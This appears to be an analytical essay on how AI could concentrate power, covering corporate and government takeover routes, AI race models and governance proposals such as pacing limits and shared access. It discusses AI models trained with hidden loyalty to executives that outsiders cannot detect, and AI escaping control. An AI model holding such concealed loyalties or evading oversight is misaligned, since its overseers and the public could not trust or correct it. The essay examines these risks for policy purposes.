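A chief executive starts with no army or legal authority, so a company would need a much larger advantage in AI than a president would. The table shows one way it might try to use that advantage.

| Step | Who could stop it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The company pulls ahead and keeps its best model to itself | The government | What the unreleased model can do |
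| A few executives gain private control of the model | The board, engineers and security staff | Who can change the model, and what the executives ask it to do |
| The government and army come to depend on the company's AI | Legislators, generals and purchasing officials | Whether the AI would put the law above the company's orders |
| The company secretly develops weapons or breaks into military networks | Police, intelligence agencies and suppliers | What its computers are doing and what parts it is ordering |
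| The company defies the government | The army, courts, and suppliers of chips and power | Whether their own systems work without the company's AI |

The board is a weaker check than its formal powers suggest. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had more power than the board because OpenAI could not operate without them. They used that power to support Altman, but they could have used it against him. Their power will shrink as AI agents take over more of the research.

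Cotra is most concerned about dependence on the company. People will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find flaws before hackers do. Auditors may need it to spot AI-enabled fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI. If one company's system, such as Claude, became vastly better than all others, only that system would be good enough to provide this protection, and people might have to rely on it even to protect them from itself.

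A government in that position couldn't easily check the AI it was buying. Cotra writes that if the AI was loyal to the company's chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole US government. Running the model on the government's own computers would prevent the company from switching it off, but the copy would keep any hidden loyalty. An independent check would have to come from another developer's AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough in capability for that in late 2026, but a much weaker system might miss a great deal. Cotra notes that keeping several companies at a similar level would be difficult and would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe.

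Alternatively, the company could withhold its best AI from the government and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. This is harder to believe, at least over a few months. Weapons need factories and test sites, which are harder to hide than software. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing, while the American military spends roughly $1 trillion a year in total and already has its weapons.

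Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would have to verify this. Cotra also proposes making companies sell whatever models they use themselves.

Companies might also gain power without confrontation. An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone hears and believes. Courts would have trouble stopping this because lobbying, donating and owning a media company are mostly legal.

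### Anthropic and the Department of War

Stead and Hobbs call a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for such risks. In early 2026 the department was using Claude on its classified networks and wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department replied that it had no plans for either, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces used their tools.

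Anthropic did not give in before the department's deadline, and on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary might exploit. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case.

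The two exceptions concerned work for which rulers have needed other people. A government needs many informers and analysts to watch its whole population, and willing soldiers to fire on a crowd. Anthropic's refusal was therefore a small version of the check that AI might remove. It also meant that unelected executives were setting limits on an elected government. Even someone who approves of these limits has reason to ask what would happen if a company chose worse ones.

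The dispute also showed that the government had more leverage than Anthropic. It could threaten much of Anthropic's business in a single day, while Anthropic could only refuse and go to court, and refusing achieves little if a competitor will sign instead. But the government allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that parts of the government already found the model hard to replace. By December it was learning from Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. This falls short of the dependence Cotra describes, because in early 2026 the armed forces could still defend the country without Claude.

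### How likely each route is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the heads of AI companies add up to only about 8%.

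These numbers are very uncertain, and the ranges around them are wide. They mix the author's gut estimates with the results of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about smaller questions. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it doesn't supply evidence about the parts. A plotter with a 50% chance of getting past each of four obstacles on a route would have a 6% chance of success. At 40% per obstacle the figure would be under 3%, and at 60% it would be 13%, and nobody can tell these three cases apart by intuition.

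The estimate is conditional, so someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and reliable control of it a 50% chance if it did, would put the overall risk from these routes at about 9%. The cut-off at 25 people also excludes some bad outcomes. Rule over the world by China's Politburo, which had 24 members when its current term began in 2022, would count, but rule by a party elite of 500 would not.

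Unlike the other routes, the route through an autocracy needs no coup, because a small group already rules and only has to win the international contest. China's shortage of chips makes a Chinese win less likely if superintelligence comes within a few years, but it is weak evidence about the 2040s.

An alliance between a president and an AI company is worrying because it would combine the president's legal authority and army with the company's AI. They are also the two parties best able to stop each other, and as allies neither would. The events of February 2026 show that a company may refuse even under heavy pressure, but that a president can look for another partner within hours.

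nonplus gives companies acting alone a low probability, chiefly because the government of the company's own country would notice its growing power and could put an end to it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise considers a private company less likely to end up ruling the world than a government project or an international one. The government's strength is not in doubt, since soldiers could walk into an American data centre tomorrow. Seeing the danger in time is harder. Officials can count a company's chips, but they may not know what an unreleased model can do, and in a fast intelligence explosion they would have months at most to find out. If they couldn't, 8% would be too low.

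Close rivals and the suppliers of chips and electricity make a corporate takeover less likely. A government that sees the danger may also take control of the company. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a corporate takeover, with the executive branch deciding what values the models have and when to release them. Britain's East India Company is a precedent. By the early nineteenth century it had some 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India, far more power than any AI company has. Parliament regulated it increasingly tightly from 1773, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories and army without giving Indians any more say in how they were governed.

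Nationalisation would remove the danger from the company but increase the danger from the head of government, unless the law gave legislators and courts some control. American presidents can't seize an industry at will. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned them the same day. Eight weeks could be most of an AI leader's time ahead, and the ruling took effect only because Truman and the officials running the mills for him obeyed it.

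## Whether to spread access to advanced AI or centralise control of it

A government that merged its leading AI companies into one project would end the race between them, but it would also remove the rivals best able to check that project. Several equally strong developers can test one another's models for hidden loyalties, and a customer refused by one can go to another. But they also rush, because each fears that another will finish first, and they give thieves more places to steal a dangerous model from.

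Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them misjudges a danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose a new system is unsafe and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% with one developer, 19% with two and 41% with five. But if a lone developer goes ahead, or uses its system to seize power, nobody else has a comparable system to stop it.

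### How the number of developers affects a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

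Suppose five teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, and none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/2. A win is worth s, so the team gains ds/2. But it would have won a fifth of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by d/5. The gain and the loss balance at s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams the loss is d/2, and neither team gains by going below complete safety. Teams in a crowded race are more reckless because each is less likely to win, and so loses less by making its wins riskier.

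The table gives the chance of disaster for the same values of µ and e.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is only just ahead can take few precautions without losing its lead. When everyone knows every team's skill and e = 1, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster. Extra teams make a narrow lead more likely.

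Extra teams can also reduce the risk, but only when each team knows its own skill and not the others', and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. In the table's riskiest case, with five fully informed teams, halving enmity (e) to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. The race would therefore be safer if rivals trusted the leader to share the benefits of its AI, even if no teams merged.

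A single team would have nobody to race, so monopoly is safest in the model. But the model leaves out what the winner does with its power, except to the extent that e reflects the other teams' fear of what the winner would do. In the model, merging five fully informed teams into two lowers the chance of disaster by about 25 percentage points. If lasting domination by the winner would be as bad as a disaster, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of domination by less than about 25 points.

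*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. Its two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once. Both firms lose everything in a disaster, which can happen only while AI is ahead of safety research. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough they can both hold back and advance no faster than safety research, because each expects that speeding up would make the other start racing. A firm that can hide its newest model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by speeding up.

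Real AI companies watch and respond to one another for years, so this is probably the better guide to whether they should know about each other's progress. It also suggests that a leader loses its lead by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, the leader pauses until the follower catches up, and then both go slowly. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but even that loss is enough to make it race.

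The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule limited the share of computing power that all three spent on making AI more capable, the best limit for the group would extend this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

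Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the companies as much as the common rule would. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to rush. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals. The percentages depend on assumed inputs, but the result counts against the idea that sharing must speed up a race.

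### The main proposals

| Proposal | What it would change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must sell any model they use internally | Outsiders could buy AI as good as the leader's | The legislature of the leading companies' country |
| Models must obey the law over the company | Executives could not order their AI to break the law | The same legislature, with an outside body to check |
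| Several institutions share access | Legislators and courts would have the same AI as the head of government | The developers and the government |
| Several states run a joint project | One developer under shared control would replace national ones | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries |
| Ban on superintelligence until it can be made safe | Nobody would have it in the meantime | Every country able to build it |
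| Agreed limits on pace | Developers would stay separate but go slower | The leading companies or their government, and eventually China |

Cotra's rule on selling internal models would give outsiders AI of the same quality as the leader's, but not the same quantity. A company could run a million copies for itself and sell access to a thousand, or charge a price that few could pay. It would also have to sell its best hacking tools to criminals, and its best outputs to anyone who wanted to train other models on them. If a model was too dangerous to sell, the rule would in effect ban the company from using it internally. That could be the rule's most valuable effect, because executives could no longer keep the most dangerous models for themselves.

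A rule that models obey the law would restrain company executives much more than it would restrain a head of government whose party controls the legislature and can change the law. The rule would also be awkward to apply across borders, because someone would have to decide which country's law came first for a model that ran a Chinese company's American factory. An inspector can't easily prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, though checking whether a company sells the model is easy.

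Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI among several independent institutions, which would put it in fewer dangerous hands than selling it to everyone. For example, a legislature could use the same model as the president's office to check a new order for legal tricks. They also want governments to buy military AI from several providers, to limit the damage from any hidden loyalty. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that removing some of them would take more than one person, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never consider one.

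A joint project would end the race among its members, and its voting rules would determine how well it prevented abuse. Suppose five states run it, each has a 10% chance of coming under a government that would misuse the AI, and each approves a sensible decision 80% of the time. If all five must agree, the chance that all five would misuse the AI is one in 100,000, but they approve only 33% of sensible decisions. If three votes are enough, the chance of misuse is still under 1%, and they approve 94% of sensible decisions. These figures assume that the five governments act independently of each other, which is rarely true of allies.

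The bigger difficulties are time and trust. The American and Soviet leaders proposed the joint fusion reactor now called ITER in 1985, but its seven partners did not sign the agreement to build it until 2006. A member of a joint AI project could also copy the model and leave. If the project succeeded, no outside developer would be strong enough to check it, so it would become a singleton governed jointly by its members. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

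A ban on superintelligence would prevent anyone from gaining its advantages while the ban lasted. Writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) sets out a way to get one in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows.

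In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree largely about that last point. American companies are far enough ahead to do the extra safety work if it takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

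A ban could also fail because of secret projects or because nobody could agree when to end it. The body that decided when superintelligence was safe would become one of the most powerful in the world. When the ban ended, the country with the most chips would start with an advantage, so others would have a reason to extend the ban or stockpile chips themselves. Better algorithms would keep weakening any limit on training, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

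Limits on pace would be less demanding for everyone. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow research regardless of which model a company used, whereas a company in a waiting period could continue its research with its previous model. Under either limit, inspectors would need to see what companies do internally. Competitors who agreed privately to slow down might also break antitrust law, so the government would have to impose the limit or authorise the agreement.

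### What companies had done by December 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. On September 29, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

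The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan expects the audits to make AI somewhat safer but not to slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, quotes the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few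 months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

According to Lifland, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks may greatly affect the sales of Anthropic's next model while barely changing when AI becomes dangerous.

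Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. The table shows how much such waits would delay later milestones if developers kept to them throughout the transition. Lifland estimated the delays to the two earlier milestones. The estimate for superintelligence comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. All the estimates use the AI Futures Project's model.

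| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each successive model. But it is far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from a slower pace. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, postponing superintelligence by a year would require a wait of almost six months.

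In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison fits if the cliff is close and nobody can see it. Lifland, who also wants a pause, still considers the 14-day wait worthwhile as practice for a longer one.

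### Whether the companies' motives matter

In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (September 2026), the writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow argues that AI companies call for restraint because they fear competition. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company that has just paid for a better model loses them as soon as a rival releases a better one. The companies would all make more money if they agreed to stop competing, but such a pact would be illegal and would leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. If the government accepted that superintelligence threatened humanity, Doctorow argues, it would have to exempt the companies from antitrust law, and it might also ban the Chinese models.

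Large technology companies have colluded before. Doctorow cites their secret agreements not to recruit one another's engineers, which Apple, Google and others gave up after the US Justice Department sued them in 2010. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

But whether AI could escape control or help someone seize power doesn't depend on the companies' motives. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits on them. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. Some of the people most worried about AI also have nothing to gain from protecting Anthropic, including Häggström, who wants the company to stop.

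The companies' motives are still a good reason to examine what they ask for. A cap on research computing power would restrict the leading companies and leave them free to compete on price, whereas a ban on open-weight models would mainly restrict their competitors. Doctorow's argument is therefore stronger against letting companies write their own agreement in private than against a limit that a government sets and checks by inspection.

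### If attack becomes easier than defence

The case for centralising control is strongest if AI makes a terrible weapon, such as an engineered virus, cheap to build and nearly impossible to stop. Suppose each holder of such a weapon independently has a 1% chance of using it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it within a year is about 2% with two holders and 63% with 100. Deterrence doesn't solve the problem, because some holders will be reckless and others won't care if they die. On this argument, somebody has to control the technology before it spreads, and only a government or alliance much stronger than everyone else could enforce that control.

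Falling training costs make it more attractive for governments to act early. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that costs $140 million to train in 2026 will cost about $650,000 by 2029, within reach of a small criminal group. A government that waited until then would have to monitor thousands of buildings instead of a few dozen, and intrude far more on ordinary life.

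A defender of monopoly can add that most people might live well under it. If AI made goods extremely cheap, even rulers who were only slightly generous could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves. But people would depend on the generosity of rulers they couldn't remove.

The argument doesn't justify a monopoly on all advanced AI. A government could restrict models that can design viruses, let everyone use versions without that ability, and give vaccine makers and software companies early access so they could prepare. Nor does control require a single ruler. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. Treaties, inspections and pressure from rival superpowers kept the number down without either superpower ruling the world. AI will be harder to contain, because anyone can copy a model's weights in hours,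 while enriching uranium takes a large factory.

The argument also depends on how long defences take to develop. If each of two holders has a 1% chance of using the weapon every year, the chance that at least one of them has used it reaches 63% after 50 years, the same as for 100 holders in a single year. Restricting a weapon to a few governments therefore gives time to develop a defence, but if no defence is possible, it only postpones the disaster.
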